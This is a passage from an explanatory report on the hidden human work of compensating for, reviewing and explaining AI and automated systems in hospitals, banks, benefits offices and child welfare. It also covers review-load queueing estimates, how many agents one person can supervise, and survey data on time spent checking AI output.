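Robots in waste work need similar attention. Fox and colleagues observed and interviewed people who kept new machines running at two US waste-work sites during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Patchwork* (2023), they coined the title term for this work and argued that discussions of collaboration between people and AI should take it into account.

Kang and Fox (2022), in *Stories from the Frontline*, describe in detail one such workplace, an American airport where they spent 20 months. A robotics company lent the airport, free of charge, four robots that cleaned floors and disinfected with ultraviolet light. In return, the company could test early software and new hardware in a large, busy building. The airport had 79 cleaners before the pandemic but only about ten when the robots arrived in March 2020, although rehiring began later.

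The cleaners had to locate the robots, check their performance and help calibrate them while covering their own routes. Cleaners on the staff during the study said they had each taken on two or three extra tasks, partly because colleagues were missing and partly because of the robots. "I can't tend to the robots all the time!" one told a manager at a morning briefing. Another complained that the robots added ten minutes to the routine. Cleaners were supposed to complete four rounds in an eight-hour shift, so the robots took up about 2% of the shift if they added ten minutes in total, or about 8% if they added ten minutes to each round.

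The cleaners who made up for the robots' limitations worked for an outside contractor, not for the robotics company or the airport. They worried about the robots' safety in crowded areas and wanted better training for everyone, including managers.

### Why good compensation hides the fault

Staff cancelled 86% of Duke's old pop-ups, so that failure was easy to measure. When a nurse makes up for a fault by reading the patient's record before each call, the extra work produces no such figure, so the people who could remove the fault have little evidence of it.

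Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed nurses at nine hospitals for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). When supplies or information were missing, nurses usually got what the patient needed and carried on, which Tucker and Edmondson call first-order problem solving. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also does something about the cause, even if that only means telling someone who could fix it. Roughly nine in ten responses were first-order.

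The nurses had good reasons for this. Hospitals valued people who could solve problems without help, nurses had little spare time, and there was often no manager nearby to tell. The quick solution also worked, at least for the patient in front of them. But if a nurse takes clean sheets from another ward, that ward may run out, and the supply room staff never learn that they are sending too few.

The incentives in the benefits office are similar. Suppose its system miscalculates income when separated parents share custody of a child. The error appears in five of the 80 flagged claims each day and takes six minutes to correct each time, so the office spends 30 minutes a day on it, or three minutes for each of ten caseworkers. Reporting it properly would take one caseworker 40 minutes. If the report led to an immediate fix, the office would recover that time within two days, but the caseworker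 who wrote it would need nearly three weeks. Many caseworkers would reasonably keep correcting the claims instead of reporting the error, and any unflagged claims with the same error would go through uncorrected.

### AI failure loops

Some workers also have reason to doubt that anyone will act on a report. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI tools in social work, home health care and school teaching, three American occupations that employ mostly women. It describes a loop in which developers and managers underrate the workers' skills and so introduce tools that don't suit the work. The tools' failures then make those skills even harder for others to recognise.

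Kawakami and colleagues identify six problems that reinforce one another. Developers misunderstand what the workers know, put managers' goals first and leave workers out of the design. Evaluations favour the AI system over the workers. The workers often can't refuse to use it, and they take the blame when it falls short. Teachers, for example, often have no say in which tutoring software their district adopts, so developers have little incentive to learn how teachers work. If the software disappoints, developers and districts may conclude that the teachers are incompetent.

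Even when teachers successfully make up for the software's gaps, they can reinforce this loop, because the next evaluation may credit the software for their work.

The three cases make the loop plausible, but they can't show that low status causes it. The researchers chose occupations they had already worked with and included no high-status occupation for comparison. Apotti's doctors have high status, and developers consulted them extensively, yet their problems also lasted for years. Status may matter more for whether people can ignore a bad tool. Kawakami and colleagues note that radiologists and judges often disregard AI recommendations, and clinicians at Duke could cancel a pop-up. *AI Failure Loops in devalued work* (Kawakami, 2026) warns that the problem may grow as more capable AI encourages developers to take on socially complex tasks in devalued occupations.

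### The case for relying on adaptation

Researchers in resilience engineering hold instead that compensating work keeps any complex system running and that nobody can design it away. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others founded this branch of safety science in the 2000s.

Like the Tavistock researchers, they start from the fact that no plan covers every situation. People adjust all the time, which is why most days go well. Investigators who study only accidents see the adjustments that failed, but not the many days when the same kind of adjustment prevented an accident, so they conclude that people should stick to the procedure. The physician Richard Cook observed in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain faults and keep working partly because people make them work.

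Trying to eliminate the adjustments can also make a system more fragile. Each new rule or automatic step deals with a known problem but adds complexity, which creates situations nobody foresaw. If the change also removes staff or discretion, fewer people will be able to respond to those situations, and, as Bainbridge pointed out, they will have had less practice. Woods adds that organisations tend to use any improvement to work faster or do more, so the time it frees soon disappears. St Emlyn's, an emergency medicine blog, applies similar reasoning to hospitals. In the framework it presents, the most important part of a system is often "the person who keeps it from breaking today", and systems should be designed around the repair that staff already do.

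This argument is persuasive for events that nobody could have predicted, but much weaker for a fault that returns every morning in the same form. Caseworkers who correct the same custody error five times a day are dealing with a predictable problem.

### Which gaps ought to be closed

Tucker and Edmondson would close gaps that keep recurring and have a cause someone could remove. Kawakami and colleagues would also include workers in design and evaluation, since their exclusion produces many of those faults. Resilience engineers would close the gaps that prevent people from adapting, such as missing information, too little time or no authority to change an output. They would also correct managers' mistaken ideas of how staff do the work.

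These approaches often lead to the same decision. Duke required nurses to call about patients already receiving treatment, which repeatedly wasted effort and took up time that nurses and doctors needed for other patients. Boeing could have corrected the altimeter fault on flight 1951, and the crew lacked the information to adapt to it.

The disagreement is clearer over the telephone call. One emergency doctor at Duke compared the nurses to air traffic controllers, who would pass on the information "until we figure out a way to do it through the computer interface". Someone who sees the call as a substitute for a good interface would support that change, because it would eventually free the nurses' time. A resilience engineer would be more reluctant to lose a nurse who reads the record, notices that a score makes no sense and can hear that the doctor is busy. Duke's experience with pop-ups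 is a reason for caution, although it doesn't prove that a better interface would fail.

For an employer deciding whether developers should fix a problem or staff should handle it, the most useful test is whether the problem recurs. The custody error in the benefits office does, so developers should fix it. A claimant with a court order unlike any the office has seen needs a caseworker with time to read it. To tell recurring faults from unusual cases, the office needs a record of caseworkers' corrections. Star and Strauss's warning applies to this record, because caseworkers are less likely to keep it honestly if managers use it to judge how fast they work.

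## What staff do when an AI output conflicts with policy

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged a new patient for sepsis. She was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's protocol called for immediately giving a large dose of intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway.

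Hart refused, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). A doctor who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), written with the Associated Press, says instead that the patient received fluids slowly after the doctor intervened. Both accounts seem to rely mainly on Hart, and the hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case. In both accounts, the flag led to the order, and nobody changed the order until a doctor objected.

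The hospital also said it regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. By that standard Hart did his job, although he disobeyed an instruction based on the hospital's own protocol. At Duke, a nurse who received a sepsis alert had to phone a doctor, who decided whether to treat. In Henderson, the protocol turned the alert into an order before anyone had examined the patient.

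### One claim, six responses

Staff in Hart's position can comply with the output, override it, escalate the conflict, change the inputs, work around the system, or present the result differently. Overriding an output means replacing it or setting it aside. Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he needed a doctor to order something else.

Suppose the benefits office's rules exclude anyone with more than $10,000 in savings. A claimant has $14,000, of which $9,000 is injury compensation paid two months ago. The written policy lets caseworkers disregard such compensation for a year if the claimant needs it for costs from the injury. The AI system checks only the total and recommends refusal. A second tool, which estimates entitlement from bank records, shows the claimant as eligible.

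The second tool's output supports an exception only because its records are three months old and don't include the compensation. The output will change to a refusal once someone updates them. The caseworker has to find this out before relying on the tool, so the disagreement between the tools adds work even though one of them gives the right answer.

Accepting the AI's recommendation to refuse the claim is the least work for the caseworker, because it takes one click. The claimant then loses the benefit, and the office may have to deal with an appeal. The file will show that a caseworker reviewed the recommendation and agreed with it, so an auditor could easily count the claim as a success for the system.

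To override the refusal, the caseworker must find the exception in the policy, ask the claimant for evidence of the costs and write down a reason. This might take 15 minutes, and it puts the caseworker's name on a decision that goes against the system's recommendation. Overriding also leaves the most useful record of the six, as long as the form has room for the reason. If the only suitable option on the menu is "other", the office will know that the caseworker disagreed but not why.

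Escalating takes a second person's time and delays the payment. It also depends on finding someone with the authority and willingness to act. Hart raised his concern with the charge nurse, who repeated the protocol, and the doctor was nearby only by chance. Unlike a conversation in the corridor, a written referral leaves a record of the conflict.

Staff can also escalate a concern about a whole system. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, asked for a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. The union's contract allowed this. Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers and that she felt they saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital chose not to adopt the sensor, saying its alerts offered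 no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

The caseworker could instead leave out the compensation and enter savings of $5,000. The system would then recommend approval and require no justification. The claimant would get the right result quickly, but the file would contain a false figure, and the system would appear to have handled the claim correctly. If an auditor compares the file with the bank statement, the caseworker may face discipline. In the 1980s, Gasser saw office workers enter false data for similar reasons.

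Staff can also change the inputs honestly. In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a banker asked about a rejected application, "Which levers do I need to pull?" Correcting a mistyped income or advising an applicant to pay off a debt can change the result.

A workaround leaves the system's decision in place and achieves the needed result another way. The caseworker might pay the claimant from a separate hardship fund. The claimant gets help quickly, but the claim remains refused, and the next person to open the file won't know why the office paid someone it had turned down. Workarounds can also disrupt other people's work. A supply chain analyst whom Lee and colleagues interviewed complained that ignoring the system's output "breaks everything for everyone else".

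Finally, the caseworker can let the refusal stand but give the claimant a different reason for it, for instance that the rules on savings have become stricter. This avoids an awkward conversation about a decision the caseworker can't defend. However, the claimant never hears about the exception and has no reason to ask for it. The reason in the file also differs from the one the claimant was given. Rewording an output in plain language is harmless, and often necessary, as long as the reason stays the same.

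A manager who measures disagreement with the system by counting overrides will miss most of these responses. Suppose ten caseworkers each receive a claim like this one and think refusal is wrong. Three comply, two override and two change the figures. One asks a supervisor who is too busy to answer, one uses the hardship fund and one gives the claimant a different reason. The manager counts two overrides and concludes that staff disagreed in 20% of cases, although they disagreed in all ten.

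Overriding the AI output is the right response for this claim because the written policy allows caseworkers to make the exception. However, overriding takes them much longer than accepting the output and is more likely to draw questions.

### Assistant, arbiter or manager

Some workers can't override an AI output because they have no authority over the decision. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers in the United States: six in health care, five in finance and five in management settings such as scheduling and recruitment. Each had used an AI system for at least three months. The interviews took place at work and lasted about an hour and a half, and participants both described and demonstrated the system.

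The researchers compared who issued each decision with who had to justify it or absorb its consequences. They found that AI systems played three roles:

- An assistant supports a decision that the worker makes.
- An arbiter makes a decision that the worker has to explain to someone else.
- A manager directs the work, or makes recommendations that workers are expected to follow.

The health care workers used AI tools as assistants, but made the final decision themselves and were accountable for it. "The human is still the gold standard," said one radiologist, who wanted the tool to warn of conditions that made it less reliable, such as a poor-quality scan. Experts wanted brief signals they could check against their own judgement and trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from, but their systems gave both groups the same output.

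In finance, automated underwriting systems acted as arbiters, approving or denying loans, and bankers told customers the result. One banker described being "the person sitting in front of the customer" who had to explain the system's decision. Another had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one denied, and could only apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies linked to medical insurance or natural disasters, where their experience suggested that the system had missed important context. They had little opportunity to add it or change the result.

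In the management group, systems assigned shifts, allocated resources or recommended job candidates. Workers could sometimes depart from the output but had to defend doing so. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At a chain where two participants worked, someone visited to check that the crew were following the schedule. One crew member said they followed it for a while after each check and then went back to their own way of working.

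That crew member also wondered why the system always gave the same colleague the same station. An explanation of one day's schedule wouldn't have answered the question. Lee and colleagues argue that workers under such a system need to see patterns over time and have a way to challenge them. They also found that workers missed the conversations with managers and colleagues in which they used to learn the job and negotiate exceptions.

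Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry to describe workers still answering for outcomes after some or all of the authority has shifted to an AI system. The asymmetry was small for the clinicians and clearest for the bankers, who had to explain decisions they could neither fully understand nor correct. It was partial in the management group, where workers kept some freedom to act but had to justify departing from the AI's output, though not following it.

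These roles depend on the rules around a system as much as on its design. The protocol expected Hart to follow the sepsis flag, so the flag acted more like a manager, even though it looks like an assistant. The benefits system could play all three roles. It assists caseworkers with the 80 flagged claims, which they decide themselves. For the 320 unflagged claims, it is an arbiter whenever a caseworker has to explain a refusal. If supervisors start questioning every override, it also becomes something of a manager for the flagged claims.

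The study included only 16 people, so it can't establish how common each role is. Each role also corresponded mostly to one type of workplace, so Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. Bankers, for example, may need explanations for customers simply because banking involves customers. The researchers did not interview customers, or the executives and designers who set up the systems, and working conditions outside the United States may differ. The management category covers both compulsory shift schedules and recommendations to recruiting teams, which constrain people in very different ways. The distinction between authority and accountability is still useful because an employer can apply it to each decision without first classifying its AI system.

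### Explaining decisions that staff did not make

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compared a large German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In all three, managers had given an AI tool decisions that experts used to make, and the experts still had to explain the results to the people who depended on them. Loan consultants at the bank often invented a reason for the result, whereas the bankers in Lee and colleagues' study admitted to customers that they didn't know the reason.

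The researchers combined three separate field studies. At the bank, Mayer observed about 31 days of work and spoke to 55 loan consultants and 15 customers between 2019 and 2025. The other two studies involved about 170 days of observation at the plant-breeding company and about 180 in recruitment.

Before 2017, the bank's consultants had considerable discretion. They could approve a borderline loan at a higher interest rate, for example, and explain a refusal by showing the customer that the debt would be unaffordable. The bank then introduced a tool that decided whether to lend and on what terms. Consultants entered the customer's data and clicked a button to get the decision. After a refusal, the tool gave a page of reasons, but these could be vague or puzzling. One consultant described a customer with above-average income and no debts whom the tool rejected for an "unstable financial situation".

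Consultants kept the screen turned away from customers and explained decisions with reasons from their own experience. They might cite a new income threshold or a bad credit history, whether or not it had affected the decision. "How should the customer know?" one asked. Mayer and colleagues call this masking. The consultants feared that customers would see no point in visiting a branch if they knew a machine made the decisions. In earlier research by Mayer and two colleagues, described by the University of Passau, experienced loan consultants felt challenged and devalued when a system took over their decisions.

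Customers did not always believe the reasons consultants gave. A consultant told one customer that he had been refused because of a problem in his credit history. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. "Mhm, okay, weird," the customer replied. Others assumed that the consultant knew best or decided to try another bank. Few complained, and most applied for a loan only once every few years, so consultants seldom learned that their explanations had failed. The consultants had been trying to protect the value of personal advice, but by 2025 the bank's managers were worried that customers would see no value in it.

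Masking also does practical harm. A customer who believes in a non-existent credit entry may spend weeks looking for it and never deal with the real obstacle. A white paper by SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes that lenders have limited ability to detect and correct wrong credit scores, and that this is hard to reconcile with laws requiring some form of explanation to consumers. If the consultant gives a different reason from the one in the bank's records, the customer may be satisfied with a false explanation.

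Some lenders work differently from this bank. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, several people usually take part in a lending decision, and they often intervene in automated results.

Senior managers at a consumer goods firm had often dismissed recruiters' choice of candidates, claiming to know better what the business needed. In 2018 the firm introduced a tool that scored candidates' personality traits, and recruiters lost access to CVs and motivation letters. The recruiters still embraced the tool as a way to gain influence, and they put its scores and graphs in their presentations. This worked at first, but managers soon began asking what the numbers meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. When the recruiter said it was low, the manager asked what it was being compared with.

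The recruiters then spent four months with the developers redesigning the report. The new version compared each candidate with the firm's high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions about the candidate's weaker traits. Managers began using it, and one cited a candidate's score of over 1,000 as a reason to hire her despite doubts about her motivation. But the recruiters had written the descriptions and chosen the comparison groups, so the report contained much of their judgement. Managers saw it as a neutral measurement from the tool and overlooked the recruiters' role. The bank customers had made the opposite mistake, attributing a refusal decided by the tool to a person's expertise.

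Seed sorters at the plant-breeding company had judged quality by sight and touch. A new machine photographed and sorted the seeds in one operation, so the sorters could not override it. When supply chain managers asked why it had rejected a batch, sorters named something familiar, such as colour, without knowing if that was the reason. "You can't just tell them the model made it this way," one said. This was also masking, but the sorters worked with the same managers continually, and the managers complained because they needed to know exactly what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to.

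The sorters responded by studying the machine's images. They learned to link patterns in the images to problems such as slow or uneven growth, and ran small research projects to compare the images with results in the field. They also began meeting the managers every week. The managers came to rely on the sorters' explanations, including when buyers complained and asked for refunds.

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences to two conditions. Experts hid the tool when clients already valued their expertise and displayed it when clients did not. They improved their explanations when they met the same clients often enough to learn what was missing. This account fits the cases well, but there are only three, and none involves experts whom clients distrust and rarely meet. The study also provides better evidence on whether clients accepted the explanations than on whether they were correct.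 For example, a seed sorter may link a feature of an image to poor growth even though the machine rejected the batch for another reason.

The benefits office resembles the bank in that claimants rarely deal with the same caseworker twice, and many will assume that the caseworker knows the rules. Unlike the bank's customers, claimants can't go elsewhere. Appeals could reveal misleading explanations, but only if someone compares what the claimant heard with what the system recorded.

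### Defaults in child welfare

Unlike the German loan consultants, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have been able to override their tool for years, but their experience shows that pressure can remain. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information and the tool scores the family from 1 to 20. The score predicts the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home if the county investigates.

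The software defaults to an investigation for the highest scores, and to no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven years old. Supervisors can override either default and "do so regularly", according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed the county's call screeners and supervisors. They found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much these workers relied on the tool. Workers also saw a mismatch between their concern with whether a child was safe now and the tool's estimate of the chance of a later removal.

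A default puts pressure on supervisors even if they are free to change it. If a supervisor overrides a high-risk default and the child is later hurt, the record will show who set the warning aside, but hardly anyone will blame a supervisor who accepts the default if investigators then trouble a family for nothing. A cautious supervisor may therefore accept high-risk defaults they doubt, for fear of becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

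GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that when workers overrode the tool, their decisions reduced the racial disparities in its recommendations, whether or not they intended this. One worker discounted an old record, saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". An override rule that discouraged such judgements would have made the disparities worse. This evidence is several years old and comes from one county, so it is a better guide to how defaults influence people than to the current tool.

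### How both instructions become official policy

Managers who tell staff both to follow the tool and to use their judgement may have good reasons for each. Following the tool makes decisions quicker and more consistent, and the German bank's managers expected it to reduce customer defaults. In scheduling, as the supply chain analyst complained, one person not following the tool can disrupt everyone else's plans.

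Staff need judgement because no tool covers every case, but organisations also have other reasons to keep people involved. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a paper on consumer lending, lists several roles for the "human in the loop", including correcting the system's recommendations, helping others use it, and carrying accountability and liability for the result. A manager who wants errors corrected has to give staff the time and power to disagree with the system, while one who mainly wants a responsible person on record needs only a name and a signature. Both can support the same human review policy without noticing that they want different things from it.

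The two instructions also agree most of the time, because when the flag is right, nurses give the same treatment whether they follow it or think the case through. The instructions conflict only when the flag is wrong, often when someone is in a hurry, and managers who see the totals may never notice.

Sometimes the instructions don't contradict each other, but following one leaves less time for the other. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser said decisions remained with the care teams. A nurse can therefore disagree with any alert after evaluating it, but isn't free to spend that time on another patient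 who seems to need it more.

Staff usually have to resolve the conflict themselves. The simplest way is to follow the tool in ordinary cases and disagree only when the stakes are high enough to justify an argument, as Hart did. Others comply while someone is checking, like the crew member with the shift schedule, or get a more senior person to take responsibility. These are sensible ways to cope with what psychologists call role conflict, but similar cases may end differently depending on who is on duty and how confident they feel.

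People may also avoid finding out about a conflict. In Chan's experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. If an explanation revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants became more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or left out demographic details, which suggests that participants were avoiding an uncomfortable fact and not just extra reading. An employer that rewards staff for agreeing with a tool could similarly discourage them from looking for reasons to disagree.

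An employer could remove much of the contradiction by stating which instruction takes priority. The benefits office, for example, could tell caseworkers that a written exception always overrides the system's recommendation, and that a one-line note citing the exception is enough. In less predictable cases, staff need some assurance that they won't be penalized for reasonable disagreement. Euronews reported that National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice. That protection would have made it safer for Hart to refuse, although he would still have needed a doctor to change the treatment.

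## How much work oversight takes

An ordinary review might take six minutes, but a caseworker who thinks a written exception may conflict with the AI system's recommendation needs about 15. The extra time hardly matters for one claim, but over a day it can add up enough to put the office behind.

### The review load at the benefits office

Suppose two of the office's ten caseworkers spend the day reviewing the 80 flagged claims. At 6 minutes each, the claims take 480 minutes. Each reviewer has about 360 usable minutes after breaks, meetings and phone calls, so the two have about 720. Their occupancy, the share of usable time spent on reviews, is 480 ÷ 720, or about 67%.

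If 20 of the 80 recommendations seem to conflict with a written policy and take 15 minutes each, the work rises to 60 × 6 + 20 × 15 = 660 minutes, and occupancy to 92%. Most of the 20 will prove correct, but the caseworker has to read the policy to know that. The reviewers still finish with an hour to spare between them. A half-hour meeting that both attend would use up that hour, and they would run out of time if seven more of the 80 recommendations seemed to conflict with policy.

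In other offices, the people who prepare the work can quickly increase the review load. Tate and Yang write that someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and that an expert then spends hours correcting it. If each correction takes three hours, one person producing these reports nonstop would keep 6 to 12 experts busy. Tate and Yang estimate that drafting a document used to take about 80% of the work and reviewing it 20%, and that the split has now reversed. They base this on their industry panel and did not time anyone.

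### Why delay grows faster than work

The conflicting claims add 38% to the work at the benefits office, but they add far more to the delay. If each reviewer has a separate queue, the average time from a claim's arrival to its completion is roughly

s ÷ (1 − ρ)

where s is the average handling time and ρ is occupancy. In the first case this is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.667), or 18 minutes. In the second, the average handling time is 660 ÷ 80 = 8.25 minutes, so the result is 8.25 ÷ (1 − 0.917), or 99 minutes.

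The formula follows from the average number of claims ahead of a new one, which is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). That is 2 claims at 67% occupancy and 11 at 92%. The reviewer has to review those and then the new claim, which takes 3 × 6 = 18 minutes in the first case and 12 × 8.25 = 99 minutes in the second.

Delay rises so steeply because reviewers can't save up idle time. Twenty minutes without claims don't help a reviewer who then receives six at once, because clearing them takes spare time after they arrive. A reviewer has about 20 spare minutes an hour at 67% occupancy but only about five at 92%.

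This is the simplest model in queueing theory, and it rests on several assumptions:

- Claims arrive one at a time, at random, at a steady average rate.
- Handling times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones.
- Each reviewer takes claims in order and works at the same pace however long the queue is.
- The queue has been running long enough to settle at its average length.

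A real office will not meet all of these assumptions. If every review took exactly 6 or 15 minutes, the average delays would be 12 and 64 minutes instead of 18 and 99. If both reviewers took claims from one shared queue, the original model would give averages of about 11 and 52 minutes. The last assumption matters most at high occupancy, because a queue at 92% takes many days to settle. The 99-minute average therefore applies to an office that carries its backlog over from one day to the next. Delays would be shorter if reviewers started each morning with nothing waiting.

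The steep rise also depends on claims arriving unpredictably through the day. If all 80 were waiting at the start of the day, the average claim would take about two hours to complete in the first case and nearly three in the second, so the time would rise only in proportion to the work. An office that receives its claims in one overnight batch can therefore run its reviewers at higher occupancy than one that must answer each claim as it arrives.

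### Reviews that find nothing

Suppose 8 of the system's 400 daily recommendations are wrong, and 6 of those 8 are among the 80 flagged claims. The reviewers then find nothing wrong in 74 of their 80 reviews, and 2 of the 320 unflagged claims go through with errors.

The flags are still useful, because about 1 in 13 flagged recommendations is wrong, compared with 1 in 160 of the others. In the simpler case, with no policy conflicts, the reviewers spend 480 minutes to find 6 errors, or 80 minutes for each. Reviewing the unflagged claims as well would take another 1,920 minutes a day and more than five extra reviewers. It would find 2 more errors, at 16 hours each. Few offices would pay for that, although each missed error affects a claimant.

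These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see, which is optimistic because people are more likely to miss rare errors.

Better recommendations don't reduce this work by themselves. If the developers halved the errors to 4, and the system flagged 3 of those, the two caseworkers would still review 80 claims in 480 minutes. They would find no error in 77 of them and spend 160 minutes for each error they found. The review load depends on how many claims the system flags, so the office saves time only if the system also flags fewer claims. To do that, the office has to know which flags it can safely drop.

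### How many agents one person can supervise

Someone who supervises AI agents has a different problem, because each agent needs attention only from time to time. Robotics researchers studied this problem in the early 2000s to find out how many robots one operator could control. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out. In its common form, it is one plus the ratio of the time a robot can run unattended to the time it needs from the operator at each turn.

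If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can keep five agents busy (a fan-out of 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5). While the first agent runs, the person can attend to the other four for 5 minutes each, and then the first needs attention again. More agents would add no output. With ten, the person would get back to each agent every 50 minutes, so each would run for 20 minutes, receive attention for 5 and stand idle for 25.

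The limit of five is too high for most real work. It keeps the person occupied 100% of the time, with no breaks or other tasks. If two agents finish at the same moment, one has to wait, and the person never has spare time to catch up. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of unmanned aircraft, added such waiting times to the formula.

People also need time to remember what an agent was doing. If that takes 2 minutes each time they return to an agent, fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 7 + 1, or just under 4. The formula also holds only if 5 minutes is enough to check 20 minutes of an agent's work, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

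AI agents also present every request for attention as equally urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer who compared agents to children, one wanting a juice box opened and another bleeding from a cut finger, who both ask with the same alarm. The engineer has to look at both requests to find out which one matters, which also takes time.

Unattended runs have often been much shorter than 20 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, in which the median run of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by January 2026. If each 45-second run needs one minute of attention, fan-out is only 1.75, so a second agent would spend part of its time waiting.

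That fits *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, in which Jellyfish Research found that 84% of users ran only one or two agents at a time. Even those who ran several spent 80% of their time with one of them. Jellyfish Research suggests that people may reach the limit of their attention after two agents, or that the other agents may be doing small jobs in the background. As unattended runs get longer, the formula allows more agents per person, but each run also leaves more work to check.

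### What workers report

*Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) presents the full results of the Work AI Index 2026, the survey behind Glean's figures on missing context and unexplained work. The 6,000 respondents all worked at least 30 hours a week and answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Half were in the United States and the rest were in the United Kingdom and Australia.

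Respondents spent 6.4 hours a week on botsitting: 2.3 giving AI tools context, 2.2 supervising outputs, 1.7 debugging, and 0.2 on other tasks such as cleaning up and switching between tools. Botsitting took 37% of their time with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. They spent another 36% using AI to produce work and 27% learning about the tools or building agents. They said 36% of their AI sessions failed, meaning they had to start again or substantially rework the result.

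Staff spend 3.9 hours a week supervising and debugging, the only tasks counted here that are human oversight in the sense of judging outputs and stepping in. The largest single item is supplying context, which makes up for gaps in the system's design and happens before there is any output to judge, so an employer who counted only checking time would miss it.

The 6.4 hours may not all be wasted. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. In the past month, 79% of the first group had caught and fixed an AI error, compared with 64% of the second. The survey can't show that the extra checking caused the reported improvements.

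Hinds and colleagues use "botshitting" to mean delivering AI-generated work that people haven't verified, don't fully understand or couldn't defend. They report that 69% of AI users admit to it, but this figure appears to include people who used unapproved tools (38%), broke the rules for approved ones (37%) or blamed AI for their own mistakes (28%). Someone can use an unapproved tool and still check all of its output. The more useful figures for oversight are the 39% who sometimes deliver work they haven't fully checked and the 12% who knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong.

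Both the extra work and the shortcuts were more common among people who used AI for more of their working time:

| Share of work time involving AI | 1–19% | 20–49% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently make AI usable | 35% | 65% | 74% |
| Clean up AI-assisted work weekly | 20% | 30% | 39% |
| Average time for each clean-up | 19 min | 22 min | 23 min |
| Deliver work they couldn't explain | 24% | 43% | 54% |
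| Admit at least one form of "botshitting" | 50% | 73% | 82% |

This pattern is partly due to volume, since someone who produces ten AI-assisted documents a week has more chances to leave one unchecked than someone who produces one. Each clean-up takes heavy users about as long as it takes others, so they lose more time mainly because they clean up more often.

The survey averages don't represent a benefits office well. Among government workers, 63% used AI, compared with 87% of all respondents, and 41% spent any time debugging or refining AI tools, compared with 72%. In health care, 32% said they sometimes delivered work they had not fully checked, slightly below the average. The average respondent supervised AI for 2.2 hours a week alongside other work, whereas the two benefits reviewers would each spend five and a half hours a day on it at 92% occupancy.

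Glean sells AI software, so it too has an interest in these results, although academics from several universities worked on the survey. The data are self-reported, and few people can say accurately how many hours they spent last week on a task they never recorded. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their sample has a higher share of AI users, senior staff and technology workers than the wider workforce. They report that the main findings hold after adjusting for role, industry and how heavily people use AI.

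AI tools have also improved a great deal since January 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* discusses a report in which Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest internal engineering tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The 36% failure rate is probably too high for the best tools now. Oversight hours may not have fallen as much, since people tend to give better tools more work. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half between October 2025 and April 2026, but this measures the kinds of task people brought to the tool, not how long they spent fixing its mistakes.

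### What the clock shows

Fewer studies measure workers' time than ask workers to estimate it, and the two methods don't always agree. In a randomised trial that the research group METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. METR has since said that newer tools probably do speed developers up. The difference between the developers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them.

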